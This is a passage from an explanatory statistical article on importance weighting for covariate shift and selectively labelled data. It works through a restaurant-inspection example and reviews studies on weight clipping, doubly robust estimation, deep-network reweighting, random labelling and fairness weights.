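This is the rate to expect across the city, since half of its restaurants have a 5% error rate and half have 30%.

If the city only wants to know about the 600 restaurants it hasn't inspected (140 large and 460 small), the weights become 0.26 and 7.67 respectively, and the estimated error rate rises to 24.2%. The weights are now proportional to the odds of having no label, $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the chance of a label. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) describe *balance*, a software package from Meta that uses this version for surveys. There, $p$ is the probability that a case comes from the sample and not from a separate list representing the target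 population.

### Estimating the chance of a label

With one yes-or-no feature, the city can count how many restaurants of each kind it inspected and weight them to match the citywide proportions, which survey statisticians call post-stratification. This becomes unreliable with many features, because few restaurants share the same combination and a handful of labelled ones can end up with very large weights. Another survey method, raking, needs only the city's totals for each feature. It adjusts the weights to match the totals for the first feature, then the second, and repeats until all the totals roughly agree. Combinations of features can still be out of proportion.

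When there are many features, the usual approach is to train a classifier to tell labelled cases from unlabelled ones, as in the test for selection described earlier, and use its predicted probability as $P(r=1 \mid x)$. Training this classifier doesn't require outcomes, so the city can use all 1,000 restaurants. The *balance* package uses logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks or removes the coefficients of features that don't help predict selection.

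If the classifier memorises which restaurants the city inspected, as it can in the test for selection, it gives each of them a probability close to 1. All 400 weights are then close to $0.4/1$, and equal weights don't correct the bias. To avoid this, the city can estimate each restaurant's probability with a classifier trained only on other restaurants.

The city also has to choose which features to include when estimating the weights. Zadrozny recommends including every variable that affected selection, even those with no direct effect on the outcome. Sarig and colleagues warn that features unrelated to the outcome make the weights more variable for no benefit. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) quantifies this effect in a simple model. Each irrelevant feature that differs between the two groups multiplies the main term of the error by $1 + \tau^2/3$, where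 $\tau$ measures the size of the difference. Ten such features with $\tau = 0.5$ would more than double that term.

The two pieces of advice are compatible in principle, because the weights need to include a feature only if it is related to both the chance of being labelled and the model's errors. It's often hard to know whether a static covariate such as district is related to both. Leaving it out risks bias, but keeping it in may reduce precision.

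### What the weights assume

The correction rests on three assumptions:

- **Selection depends only on recorded features.** In symbols, $P(r=1 \mid x, y) = P(r=1 \mid x)$.
- **Overlap holds.** $P(r=1 \mid x) > 0$ for every combination of features in the target population.
- **The outcome depends on the features in the same way in both populations.** $P_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{source}}(y \mid x)$, where the source is the population from which the labels came.

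If the target is the same 1,000 restaurants in the same period, the third assumption holds automatically. It has to be assumed separately when the city uses the model next year or another city adopts it.

Reweighting can't help without overlap, that is, when a group in the target population is missing from the labelled subset. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset that includes only men, so there are no women whose weight could be increased. Laforgue and Clémençon also argue that no learning method can have statistical guarantees if nobody understands the mechanism that biased the sample.

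### Fewer effective labels

In the weighted calculation, 40 small restaurants supply half of the total weight, so a few unusual ones can move the result a lot. A standard measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The 400 weights sum to 400 and their squares sum to about 1,111, so the effective sample size is $400^2/1{,}111 = 144$. With the weights for the 600 uninspected restaurants, it is 67.

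Sarig and colleagues note that the statistician Leslie Kish's formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. In the example they are related, because the model's errors are more common, and so more variable, among the small restaurants that carry the large weights. The weighted error rate of 17.5% has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points. A random sample of 107 restaurants would be as precise, so the formula's effective sample size of 144 is too high. The formula also assumes the labels are independent, and repeated inspections of the same restaurants would reduce the effective sample size further.

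### Clipping the largest weights

One remedy is to set an upper limit $B$ and replace each weight with

$$w_B(x) = \min\left(w(x),\, B\right)$$

*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) uses this form and describes $B$ as a way to trade bias against variance. Lowering $B$ makes the estimate steadier but moves it back towards the biased, unweighted one. The table shows this for the restaurants, using estimates normalised by the sum of the clipped weights. The last column gives a typical total error, calculated as the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error.

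| Limit on the weights | Expected estimate | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 144 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 16.1% | 173 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 12.1% | 289 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| All weights equal | 7.5% | 400 | 1.3 | 10.1 |

A limit of 4 is very slightly better than no limit. A limit of 2 doubles the effective sample size but worsens the estimate, which then understates the error rate by more than 5 points. The effective sample size is therefore a poor guide for choosing the limit, because it measures only the variance.

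The best limit also depends on the amount of data. With 100 times as many labels in the same proportions, the typical error would be about 0.4 points without clipping and 1.4 points with a limit of 4, because more data reduces the variance but not the bias. *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data* (2019) proposes a limit that rises with the sample size, but it ignores cases with weights above the limit instead of clipping them. With a limit of 4, that would discard all 40 small restaurants and give an error rate of 5%.

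### Training with weights

To train a model with importance weights, the city multiplies each labelled case's loss by its weight and fits the model to minimise the total. Researchers usually trace this method to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), although Laforgue and Clémençon point out that Manski and Lerman considered a simpler version in 1977.

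Shimodaira's main result is that the best weights depend on whether the model can represent the true relationship between inputs and labels. Full importance weighting is best when the sample is large and the model is too simple, while no weighting is best when the model has the right form. For moderate samples, the best weights lie somewhere in between.

A straight line fitted to a curve shows why. Suppose again that the true risk of failure is 30% at a floor area of 50 square metres, 15% at 150 and 25% at 250. Each size makes up a third of the city, but this time the city does inspect some of the smallest places, which supply 10% of the labels, while the other two sizes supply 45% each. With so many labels that chance plays no part, the fitted lines are:

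| Floor area (square metres) | True risk | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| 150 | 15% | 20% | 23% |
| 250 | 25% | 22% | 21% |

The unweighted line rises with restaurant size, so it wrongly ranks the smallest restaurants as the safest. The weighted line falls, correctly ranking them as the riskiest. Its typical error across the city is 5.9 points, compared with 7.6 for the unweighted line. But it does worse on medium-sized restaurants, because no straight line fits all three sizes and the weights only affect which sizes it fits best.

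A model that estimates a separate risk for each size has no such conflict. Its estimates are 30%, 15% and 25% with or without weights, as long as there are enough labels for each size.

When the model has the right form, weights only add noise. Suppose every restaurant in the example with 360 large and 40 small restaurants has a 20% risk of failing, and the model is a single constant. The weighted and unweighted estimates both centre on 20%, but the standard error is 2.0 percentage points without weights and 3.3 with them. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) proves that when a linear model has the right form, ordinary least squares has the lowest expected error on the target population among the weighted versions considered and all averages of them. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) reaches the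 same conclusion for a broader class of models.

Nobody knows in advance how wrong a model is, so Zhang and colleagues soften the weights by raising them to a power:

$$w(x)^{\lambda}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

A power of 0 gives equal weights and a power of 1 gives the full correction. In the restaurant example, a power of 0.5 turns the weights of 0.556 and 5 into 0.75 and 2.24, so a small restaurant counts three times as much as a large one instead of nine times. Earlier methods pick one power $\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues fit the model with many powers and average the results, using unlabelled target cases to help set how much each version contributes. They prove that with enough data, the average does about as well as the best possible combination if the model is wrong, and relies mostly on nearly unweighted versions if the model is right. The proofs assume that the true weights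 have an upper limit and that the estimated weights are accurate enough.

Dockès and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They trained models to predict whether participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, smoked, using 90,000 people for training and 9,000 others with a different mix of ages for testing. Reweighting helped a linear model but made gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, less accurate. Gradient boosting was also the better model whether or not the training and test groups differed in age, so replacing the linear model would have helped more than reweighting it.

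Zadrozny tested four methods on a public dataset after making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training data. For logistic regression, the harm from the biased sample shrank as the sample grew. For naive Bayes, which treats features as unrelated within each class, adding biased data raised the error rate. A decision tree did surprisingly well. Zadrozny concluded that, given enough data, this kind of selection does not affect logistic regression because it estimates $P(y \mid x)$ directly. But this holds only if the logistic formula fits. With a curved relationship like the one between floor area and risk, logistic regression would depend on the mix of cases, as the straight line does.

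### Weighting to evaluate a finished model

Even a model that can be trained without weights should be evaluated with them, because its average error depends on the proportion of easy and hard cases, which differs between the labelled subset and the population. Zadrozny therefore considers the correction more important for evaluation than for training.

Zadrozny demonstrated reweighting on records of donations to a charity, where the average gift was 15.62. The simulated selection kept 30% of donors with lower incomes and 90% of those with higher incomes, or 60% overall. Dividing the overall rate by each group's rate gave weights of 2 and 0.67. Richer donors tended to give more, so the unweighted average was consistently too high over 1,000 simulated selections. The weighted averages centred on 15.62 but varied slightly more. This was a favourable test, because the selection probabilities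 were known exactly.

The city can also use weights to choose between models. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes importance-weighted cross-validation, which multiplies each held-out case's loss by its weight. The city should still keep all of a restaurant's cases together, either in the training part or in the held-out part, since weights can't stop a model from identifying a restaurant it was trained on.

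### A different city with selective labels

Often the model's future users are in a different place, and the labels from the original place are also selective. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, address both problems at once. They want to estimate a fixed model's average loss in a target population where nobody has any labels yet. Under the three assumptions above, and if no kind of case is vastly more common in the target than in the source, this is

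$$\psi = E_{\text{source}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)} \times \frac{r}{\pi(x)} \times \ell\right]$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the probability that a case with covariates $x$ is labelled in the source population. The first factor corrects for the difference in the mix of cases between the source and target populations, and the second corrects for selective labelling. Unlabelled cases have $r=0$, so they get zero weight.

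Suppose a second city, where 80% of restaurants are small, is considering the first city's model. The true error rate there would be $0.8 \times 30\% + 0.2 \times 5\% = 25\%$. For a small restaurant, the first factor is $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ and the second is $1/0.08 = 12.5$, so each labelled one counts 20 times. Each labelled large restaurant counts $0.4 \times 1.39 = 0.556$ times. The estimate is

$$\frac{18 \times 0.556 + 12 \times 20}{1{,}000} = 25\%$$

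Using only the first factor would give a weighted average of 12.7% over the labelled restaurants. Using only the second factor would give 17.5%, which is correct for the first city but not for the second.

### Combining weights with a prediction of the loss

A weight of 20 makes the estimate sensitive to mistakes in the estimated probabilities. Ulichney and Coston reduce this risk with a second model, $\hat\mu(x)$, which predicts the first model's loss from the features. In a slightly rearranged form, their estimate is

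$$\hat\psi = \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{\text{target}} \hat\mu(x_j) + \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \hat v(x_i)\left(\ell_i - \hat\mu(x_i)\right)$$

where $n_T$ and $n_S$ are the numbers of target and source cases, and $\hat v$ is the estimated product of the two factors. The first part averages the predicted loss over the target. The second uses the labelled cases to correct mistakes in those predictions.

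Suppose $\hat\mu$ wrongly predicts an error rate of 10% for every restaurant. The first part is then 10%. Among the labelled large restaurants there are 18 errors instead of the predicted 36, and among the small ones there are 12 instead of 4. The correction is

$$\frac{-18 \times 0.556 + 8 \times 20}{1{,}000} = 15\%$$

and the total is again 25%. Now suppose instead that the weights are wrong but $\hat\mu$ correctly predicts 5% and 30%. The first part is 25%, and the prediction errors cancel within each size, so the correction is zero whatever the weights. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust, because it needs only one of its two parts to be right.

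In practice both parts are slightly wrong. Ulichney and Coston prove that, in large samples, the remaining bias depends on products of the two parts' errors, so two small errors leave a much smaller bias. The proof requires the researcher to fit both parts on data that isn't used to compute the estimate.

### Intensive-care patients at four hospitals

Ulichney and Coston tested the method on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive-care units. They trained a model on 1,095 admissions to one hospital with a typical mix of patients and set aside 730 others from that hospital for evaluation. They then estimated the model's error at three hospitals with different mixes of age and ethnicity. The samples from those hospitals contained 1,829, 2,120 and 1,049 admissions. The 26 features, such as age band, sex, height and type of unit, were mostly static.

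In the first experiment, the patients were real but the outcomes and labels were simulated, so the researchers knew the true error. Older patients had a higher risk and a lower chance of a label. About 30% of the source patients had labels at each of eight strengths of selection, and the researchers ran each setting 20 times. They compared four estimates:

| Estimate | Bias at the three different hospitals |
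|---|---|
| Doubly robust, both corrections | Smallest |
| Doubly robust, different patients only | Too high, and more so with stronger selection |
| Doubly robust, selective labels only | Present, though close to zero at the original hospital |
| Weights alone, both corrections | Significant |

The advantage was less clear for total error, which also includes variance. Correcting only for the difference in patients did about as well as the full method at one hospital, as did correcting only for selective labels at another. At the third, the results were too uncertain to rank the methods.

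The simulated selection was also fairly mild. With the published settings, even the strongest version gives a patient in their eighties about a 25% chance of a label, compared with about 31% for a patient under 80. In the restaurant example, the chances are 8% and 72%. The experiment therefore supports making both corrections, but it doesn't show how well the method works when some kinds of case have very few labels.

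A second experiment used real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. The four outcomes were signs of heart strain, heart damage, muscle damage and low blood oxygen. The full method estimated a substantially higher error than the method that corrected only for selective labels for heart strain at two of the hospitals and for low blood oxygen at one hospital. Its estimates also sometimes differed from those of the method that corrected only for differences in patients, for example on muscle damage and low blood oxygen at the hospital with younger patients. In some other cases, all three doubly robust methods roughly agreed.

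Many patients in this experiment never had the tests, so the true error is unknown and we can't tell from the disagreements which method was right. The first assumption is also doubtful here, because doctors order a test for heart damage based on symptoms such as chest pain, while the features mainly described who the patients were and where they were treated. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that the method can fail if doctors' decisions depend on signs of severity that are missing from the data.

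## Why can a reweighted model still fail on new cases?

Importance weights change how much each labelled case counts in training. They have little effect on a model that fits every labelled case, and they become unreliable when a few cases carry most of the weight. They can't correct for information that nobody recorded. Even weights that work as intended can move errors from one group to another.

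### Fitting every labelled case exactly

If a model fits every labelled case perfectly, each case's loss is zero, so the weighted total that training minimises is zero whatever the weights. The lookup table in the restaurant example is such a model, so giving small restaurants a weight of 5 wouldn't change any of its entries. A straight line can't fit every case, so the weights determine where its errors fall. A flexible classifier with detailed static covariates is closer to the lookup table, since 12 yes-or-no features were enough to single out 91% of the labelled restaurants.

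Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, first demonstrated the problem in deep networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the share of test images that a network labelled as dogs depended strongly on the weights. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had disappeared for most weights. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first compares majority votes of nine networks and the second compares single networks, but the weights clearly made little difference.

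The effect also faded when the researchers gave 5% of the training images the wrong label, and when they trained a language model, BERT, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. BERT took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, though people usually train it for three or four. Ordinary training may therefore stop while the example weights still affect the model.

Stopping training early is one repair. A penalty on large coefficients also restored part of the effect of reweighting, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton note that the strength of the correction depends on the stopping time or the size of the penalty, and that nobody has a principled way to choose either. Discarding cases from the over-represented class did change the predictions. For the city, that would mean training on 40 large and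 40 small restaurants and discarding 320 labels.

### Changing the loss function

The usual loss for classifiers never quite reaches zero, so in principle the weights always have some influence. Let $z$ be the margin, which is the model's score for a case, counted as positive if the prediction is correct. For large margins the usual loss is close to $e^{-z}$, and a weight $w$ turns it into

$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \ln w)}$$

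A weight of 9 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. This reduction matters when the margin is 3 but hardly matters once further training has raised it to 300.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame this exponential decline and not the flexibility of the model. With the usual loss, a linear model that can separate the two classes ends up with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Giving a case a weight of 3 is like including it three times, and extra copies don't move that boundary. The researchers propose a loss that falls more slowly, in proportion to $1/z^\alpha$ for large margins. The weight then has a different effect:

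$$\frac{w}{z^\alpha} = \frac{1}{\left(z / w^{1/\alpha}\right)^\alpha}$$

It divides the margin by a constant factor, which matters just as much at a margin of 300 as at 3.

They prove that the new loss can help in a simplified setting with far more features than cases. If the classes are imbalanced enough in training, the widest-gap boundary misclassifies at least an eighth of a balanced test set. Under suitable conditions, the error with the new loss falls towards zero as the problem grows. But the proof requires much larger weights than usual. If one class is 9 times as common as the other, the weight is about $9^3 = 729$ instead of 9.

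Wang and colleagues also trained image networks until they fitted all the training data. With weights, the new loss gave up to 9% higher test accuracy than the usual one. Early stopping improved both. The new loss did about as well as specialised methods for imbalanced data. One of those methods was tuned more extensively and scored 2% higher on cats and dogs, but the difference was within the margin of error.

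The new loss restores the effect of the weights, but it doesn't prevent memorisation. The network still fits every labelled case, so it still tends to predict the old label for a restaurant it recognises. The weights can only change its predictions for cases that differ from those it has memorised, such as restaurants the city has never inspected.

### What later studies add

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why the weights matter at first. They trained a network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, it learned to distinguish the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their mathematical model of training, let $R$ be the ratio of common to rare examples. Without weights, the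 last distinction takes longer to learn than the first by a fraction

$$\sqrt{R} - 1$$

With $R = 10$, this is 216%. With weights equal to the inverse square root of each class's frequency, it drops to 13%. Both versions reach the same solution because the model can fit every label. The analysis covers how the network learns its training data, not how well it predicts new cases.

*Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that recommend medical treatments. It proves that, for one class of very flexible networks, the weights affect the path of training but not the widest-gap problem the network ends up solving.

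Weights still work if the last stage of the model is too simple to fit everything. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied a common procedure that keeps most of a trained network fixed and refits only its final layer, a linear model, on new data. Let $p$ be the share of the rarer class and $\delta$ the number of features divided by the number of cases. The weight on the rarer class that equalises the two classes' error rates is

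$$\rho = \frac{1-p}{p} + \left(\frac{1-p}{p} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2p - \delta}$$

Suppose 10% of 400 restaurants fail. The usual weight on a failure is $0.9/0.1 = 9$. The formula gives a weight of 10.4 with 12 features, 17 with 40 and 33 with 60. With 80 or more features, no weight equalises the errors. The formula assumes bell-shaped features and a squared-error loss, so these numbers are only illustrative. In tests on real images, the stronger weight helped most when there were only 20 images for refitting, though so few images made the results noisy.

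Almost all of these experiments put weights on classes rather than on the kinds of units that lack labels. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) tried to test covariate shift by changing the mix of cats and dogs within a class called "animal", and of cars and trucks within "vehicle". Every version, including the one trained without any shift, had a validation accuracy of about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Weights made no difference, but at that accuracy the test can't show whether they help. The same study did reproduce the fading effect of class weights, with three random starting points per setting.

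There is good evidence that the effect of weights fades in networks that fit their training data, but none of these studies measured it with static covariates and selectively missing labels. The zero-loss argument also applies in that setting, because it doesn't depend on where the weights come from.

### When a flexible model needs no weights

A model whose predictions don't change under reweighting may still be correct. If selection depends only on recorded features, a model that has learned the true risk for each combination of those features needs no correction.

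*Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (Bargagli-Stoffi, Landry and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to Belgian students. Flanders had tested its students' financial literacy and Wallonia had not, so the researchers used Flemish scores to predict the Walloon ones. They note that estimating the Walloon average from Flemish scores requires weights, because the two regions have different mixes of students. Predicting one student's score from known features doesn't require weights, provided the model has the right relationship between features and scores. Weighting didn't improve the predictions of a flexible tree-based model, which the researchers take as a hint that covariate shift was mild. But nobody knows the Walloon scores, so the comparison can't show whether the weighted or unweighted model was more accurate in Wallonia.

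*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) gives a general account of when weights matter in kernel ridge regression, a family of methods that ranges from straight lines to models resembling very wide neural networks. As the data grow, the fitted model approaches the best approximation it can represent, and the weights determine which population that approximation is best for. If the model can represent the true relationship exactly, every weighting leads to the same answer. Otherwise, the importance weights are needed, even for a very flexible model. For example, a method that can only draw smooth curves can't reproduce a sudden jump in risk at 100 square metres, where stricter hygiene rules might begin.

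This also explains why earlier researchers disagreed about flexible models. Most of the work that found weights unnecessary assumed that the model could represent the true relationship between covariates and labels. This assumption is more plausible for flexible models, which may be why large models often cope well with covariate shift.

These results describe what happens as the number of labels grows, and they require overlap. With one label for each of 400 restaurants, a model flexible enough to represent the true risk is also flexible enough to memorise the labels. The weights may then have no effect, even though the model hasn't learned the risk. The city can tell whether the model has learned the risk or memorised the labels only by measuring its weighted error rate on restaurants left out of training.

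### Static features that decide who gets a label

Static features can make a few weights very large. Suppose the city's 500 small restaurants are split evenly between a central and an outlying district, and 39 of the 40 labels for small restaurants come from the centre. A small restaurant then has a 15.6% chance of being labelled in the centre and a 0.4% chance in the outlying district. The weights are 2.6 for each of the 39 central restaurants and 100 for the one outlying restaurant, which has a quarter of the total weight. The estimated error rate therefore changes by 25 percentage points depending on whether the model classifies that restaurant correctly.

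The city could leave the district out when it estimates the chance of a label. Every small restaurant would then have a weight of 5, as before, but the estimate would be biased if the model did better in one district than the other. Suppose its true error rate is 5% for large restaurants, 30% for small central ones and 50% for small outlying ones, or 22.5% across the city:

| Features used for the weights | Largest weight | Effective sample size | Expected estimate | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
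|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and district | 100 | 15 | 22.5% | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Size only | 5 | 144 | 17.8% | 3.7 | 6.0 |

Here the city does better by leaving the district out and accepting the bias. With 100 times as many restaurants in the same proportions, keeping the district would be better, because the typical error would be 1.3 points with it and 4.8 without it.

Waiting for more inspections wouldn't help much, because a restaurant's district is static. A restaurant with few complaints this year may have many next year and get an inspection, but an outlying restaurant stays in its district and remains just as unlikely to get a label under the same inspection rule.

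*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* proposes a compromise between keeping and dropping features. The method trains a model to compress the features into a short summary that keeps what matters for the outcome, then bases the weights on that summary. In effect, this averages the original weights over all cases with the same summary. If the district made no difference to the outcome, the summary would omit it, and the average weight of the 40 small restaurants would be $(39 \times 2.56 + 100)/40 = 5$. The method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six datasets.

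However, if the summary omits something that affects the outcome, the bias returns. A summary learned from only 400 restaurants could also encode each restaurant's identity, which would bring back the extreme weights.

Estimating the weights more accurately solves only part of the problem. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops a way to estimate weights that have no upper limit, a case many theories rule out. But in the example above, the weight of 100 is already correct, and the result still depends on one restaurant. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that a well-chosen cap on the weights can make a model learn faster.

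When overlap is insufficient, Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues suggest making predictions only for the kinds of cases where it is adequate.

### Choosing some labels by lottery

Weights based on recorded features can't correct for selection on anything else. In the earlier example with hidden vermin, half of the inspected small restaurants failed, although only 14.5% of all small restaurants would have. The inspected ones look alike in the city's files, so they all get the same weight, and their weighted failure rate is still 50%. Reweighting also can't correct for the selection of heart patients whose doctors ordered tests because of symptoms that weren't in the ECG model's inputs.

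Correct weights exist in such cases, but the city can't calculate them. Corbin and colleagues simulated patients whose chance of having a label depended on the outcome itself. When positive cases were half as likely as negative ones to have a label, the share of positive predictions that were correct appeared to be 61% when it was actually 75%. The AUROC stayed at its true value of 0.84, so it didn't reveal the error. Weighting corrected the figures, but only because the researchers had set the chances of a label and so knew them. The city would need to know how many uninspected restaurants would fail, which is what it is trying to find out.

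A model that predicts laboratory test results can alert doctors when a test they are about to order has a predictable result, so that they can cancel it. Cancelling these tests removes the easiest cases from the data, so the model seems to get worse because its alerts are working. One proposed solution is to select some cases for labelling at random.

They trained three such models on hospital records from 2015 to 2018, one each for haematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood), troponin and sodium, and simulated their use on 10,000 tests of each kind from 2020. The procedure has four steps:

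1. If the model is confident about a result, select the case for an alert.
2. Withhold a random 5% of these alerts, so that the doctor orders the test as planned.
3. Give each test with a withheld alert a weight of $1/0.05 = 20$, and each test the model was unsure about a weight of 1.
4. Leave out any test that a doctor orders despite an alert.

The last step discards labels that the hospital already has. Doctors may override an alert for reasons that aren't in the records, so including those results would bring back the selection that the lottery is meant to remove.

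Without weights, the observed AUROC was up to 20% too low, but with them, the average over 1,000 simulations matched the true value at every alert threshold. The estimates became less precise as the share of withheld alerts shrank, because the weights grew. The study used real patients and test results but simulated alerts, so it doesn't show how doctors would behave. The method also covers only tests that a doctor was about to order, not patients for whom no doctor considered one. The researchers used it to correct the estimate of a model's performance, not to train a model.

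The city could do something similar. It could inspect 400 restaurants by its usual rule, then give each of the other 600 a 5% chance of an inspection, which adds about 30 visits. The first 400 represent only themselves and have a weight of 1. The 30 chosen by lottery represent the remaining 600 and have a weight of 20. If 100 of the 400 fail and 6 of the 30 fail, the estimated failure rate for the city is

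$$\frac{100 + 6 \times 20}{1{,}000} = 22\%$$

The margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the plausible range is roughly 14% to 30%. The 400 labels alone could only narrow the range to between 10% and 70%. The lottery works even if inspectors chose the 400 based on unrecorded tips, because the tips didn't affect the lottery. It also guarantees overlap, since every restaurant has at least a 5% chance of a label.

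A small random sample is useful because its error shrinks as more cases are added, while the bias of a selected sample doesn't. In the vermin example, the failure rate among inspected small restaurants is 35.5 points too high, however many the city inspects by the same rule. The failure rate in a random sample of just two small restaurants has a typical error of 25 points, which falls to 5.6 points with 40 restaurants.

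Thirty labels is a small number for training a flexible model, especially when each has a weight of 20. They are more useful for checking a model or making a simple correction, such as lowering the estimated risk of all small restaurants. Repeating the lottery every year would gradually add more labels. In medicine, a lottery is easier to justify for a routine blood test that the doctor already wanted than for an invasive procedure such as catheterisation.

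### Errors that move between groups

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied a side effect of another kind of weight. Their paper concerns fairness weights, which are meant to keep a model from treating groups differently, and not weights for missing labels. For a person in group $g$ with outcome $y$, the weight is

$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)} = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid g)}$$

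Reweighting makes the outcome equally common in every group. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the population and 13.5% of its members have a disease, compared with 10% of the majority. The overall rate is 10.7%, so minority members with the disease each get a weight of $0.107/0.135 = 0.79$, and majority members with the disease get 1.07. The model therefore learns to predict the disease less often in the group where it is more common.

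The researchers simulated this situation 3,000 times with accurate labels for everyone. For logistic regression, the weights raised the minority's false-negative rate (the share of people with the disease whom the model misses) from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the minority. The gap between the two groups' false-negative rates shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but about three-quarters of that reduction came from worse results for the minority.

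The pattern held for all six classifiers tested, including a random forest and a neural network. The minority's false-negative rate rose 3.9 to 6.2 points, while overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. With a decision tree, the groups had almost equal rates before weighting, and the weights created a gap of 4.3 points.

Accuracy barely changes because the weights mostly affect people near the decision threshold, where the model is about as likely to be right as wrong. Per 10,000 members of the minority, logistic regression made about 154 fewer positive predictions. About 82 of these would have been correct and 72 would have been false alarms, so the added misses and the avoided false alarms almost cancel out.

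The weights shift each group's predictions towards the overall disease rate. The larger group's predictions shift less because its own rate is closer to the overall rate. When the group with more disease was the majority, its false-negative rate rose by only 2.0 points.

The simulations assume that the labels are correct. If doctors test one group less often and miss many of its cases, the recorded rate for that group is too low. Ionescu and colleagues note that fairness weights may then partly correct the bias. Unlike fairness weights, weights for missing labels aim to match the mix of cases in the target population, not to equalise outcomes between groups, so these results don't show how much harm weights for missing labels would do.

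When a model is too simple, importance weights can also reduce errors for some cases while increasing them for others. In the earlier straight-line example, weighting improved the estimate for the smallest restaurants but worsened it for medium-sized ones. The city should therefore compare missed failures and false alarms before and after weighting, separately for each size and district. It will need enough labels from small groups to tell a real change from chance.

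## Should static covariates be removed, altered or kept?

Weights don't change the features, so a flexible model can still use static covariates to identify the restaurants in its training data. To address this directly, the city can drop some static covariates, cancel them out by predicting change, blur them during training, or limit how much they influence the prediction. Each option has a drawback, because static covariates such as old drains can have real effects.

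### Forward selection with whole restaurants held out

Forward feature selection starts with very few features and adds one at a time. Let $E(F)$ be the grouped validation error of a model that uses the feature set $F$.

1. Set some restaurants aside for a final test and divide the rest into ten groups, keeping all of a restaurant's records in one group.
2. For every pair of features, train the model on nine groups and score it on the tenth. Repeat until each group has been left out once, and average the errors to get $E(F)$.
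3. Keep the pair with the lowest error as $F$.
4. For each remaining feature $j$, calculate $E(F \cup \{j\})$.
5. If the best of these is lower than $E(F)$, add that feature to $F$ and return to step 4. Otherwise stop.
6. Train the model with the features in $F$ on all ten groups, and score it on the restaurants set aside in step 1.

The R Documentation manual *Forward feature selection* describes the search in steps 2 to 5. An option adds a feature only if the improvement exceeds the standard error of the current best model, which favours shorter feature lists. The search can also start with sets of three features rather than two, because neural networks often can't learn much from two.

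When the search ends up choosing five of 11 features, it compares 55 pairs, 9 sets of three, 8 of four, 7 of five and 6 of six, or 85 sets in all. With ten groups, that means fitting 850 models. This is far fewer than the 2,047 sets in a full search, but it can miss features that only help in combination.

The search works only if whole units are held out. Meyer and colleagues show this in their paper on the CAST package, where they map the number of plant species across South America from climate and elevation. The search cut 11 features to five. When the test places were about as far from the training places as the places being mapped, $R^2$ rose from 0.47 to 0.52. With a random split, $R^2$ was 0.71 with either set of features, which would have given no reason to drop any. They also warn that recursive feature elimination, another common method, usually ranks features on random resamples,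 which tends to put the features that cause overfitting at the top.

This method helps with predictions for restaurants the city has never inspected, as it did for new locations in Antarctica. It helps little with predicting next year's results for restaurants the city has already inspected. If the city held out later years instead, the search would keep a feature that identifies restaurants, because most restaurants get the same result again and the feature would lower the error.

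### Subtracting each restaurant's average

Suppose a hygiene score depends on a fixed level for each restaurant, $\alpha_i$, and on this quarter's complaints, $d_{it}$:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta d_{it} + \epsilon_{it}$$

The level $\alpha_i$ includes the effects of all static covariates, whether or not anyone recorded them. Subtracting each restaurant's average from both sides removes it:

$$y_{it} - \bar{y}_i = \beta\,(d_{it} - \bar{d}_i) + (\epsilon_{it} - \bar{\epsilon}_i)$$

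Here are two restaurants with three inspections each:

| | Complaints | Scores | Complaints minus average | Scores minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant A | 4, 6, 8 | 90, 86, 82 | −2, 0, 2 | 4, 0, −4 |
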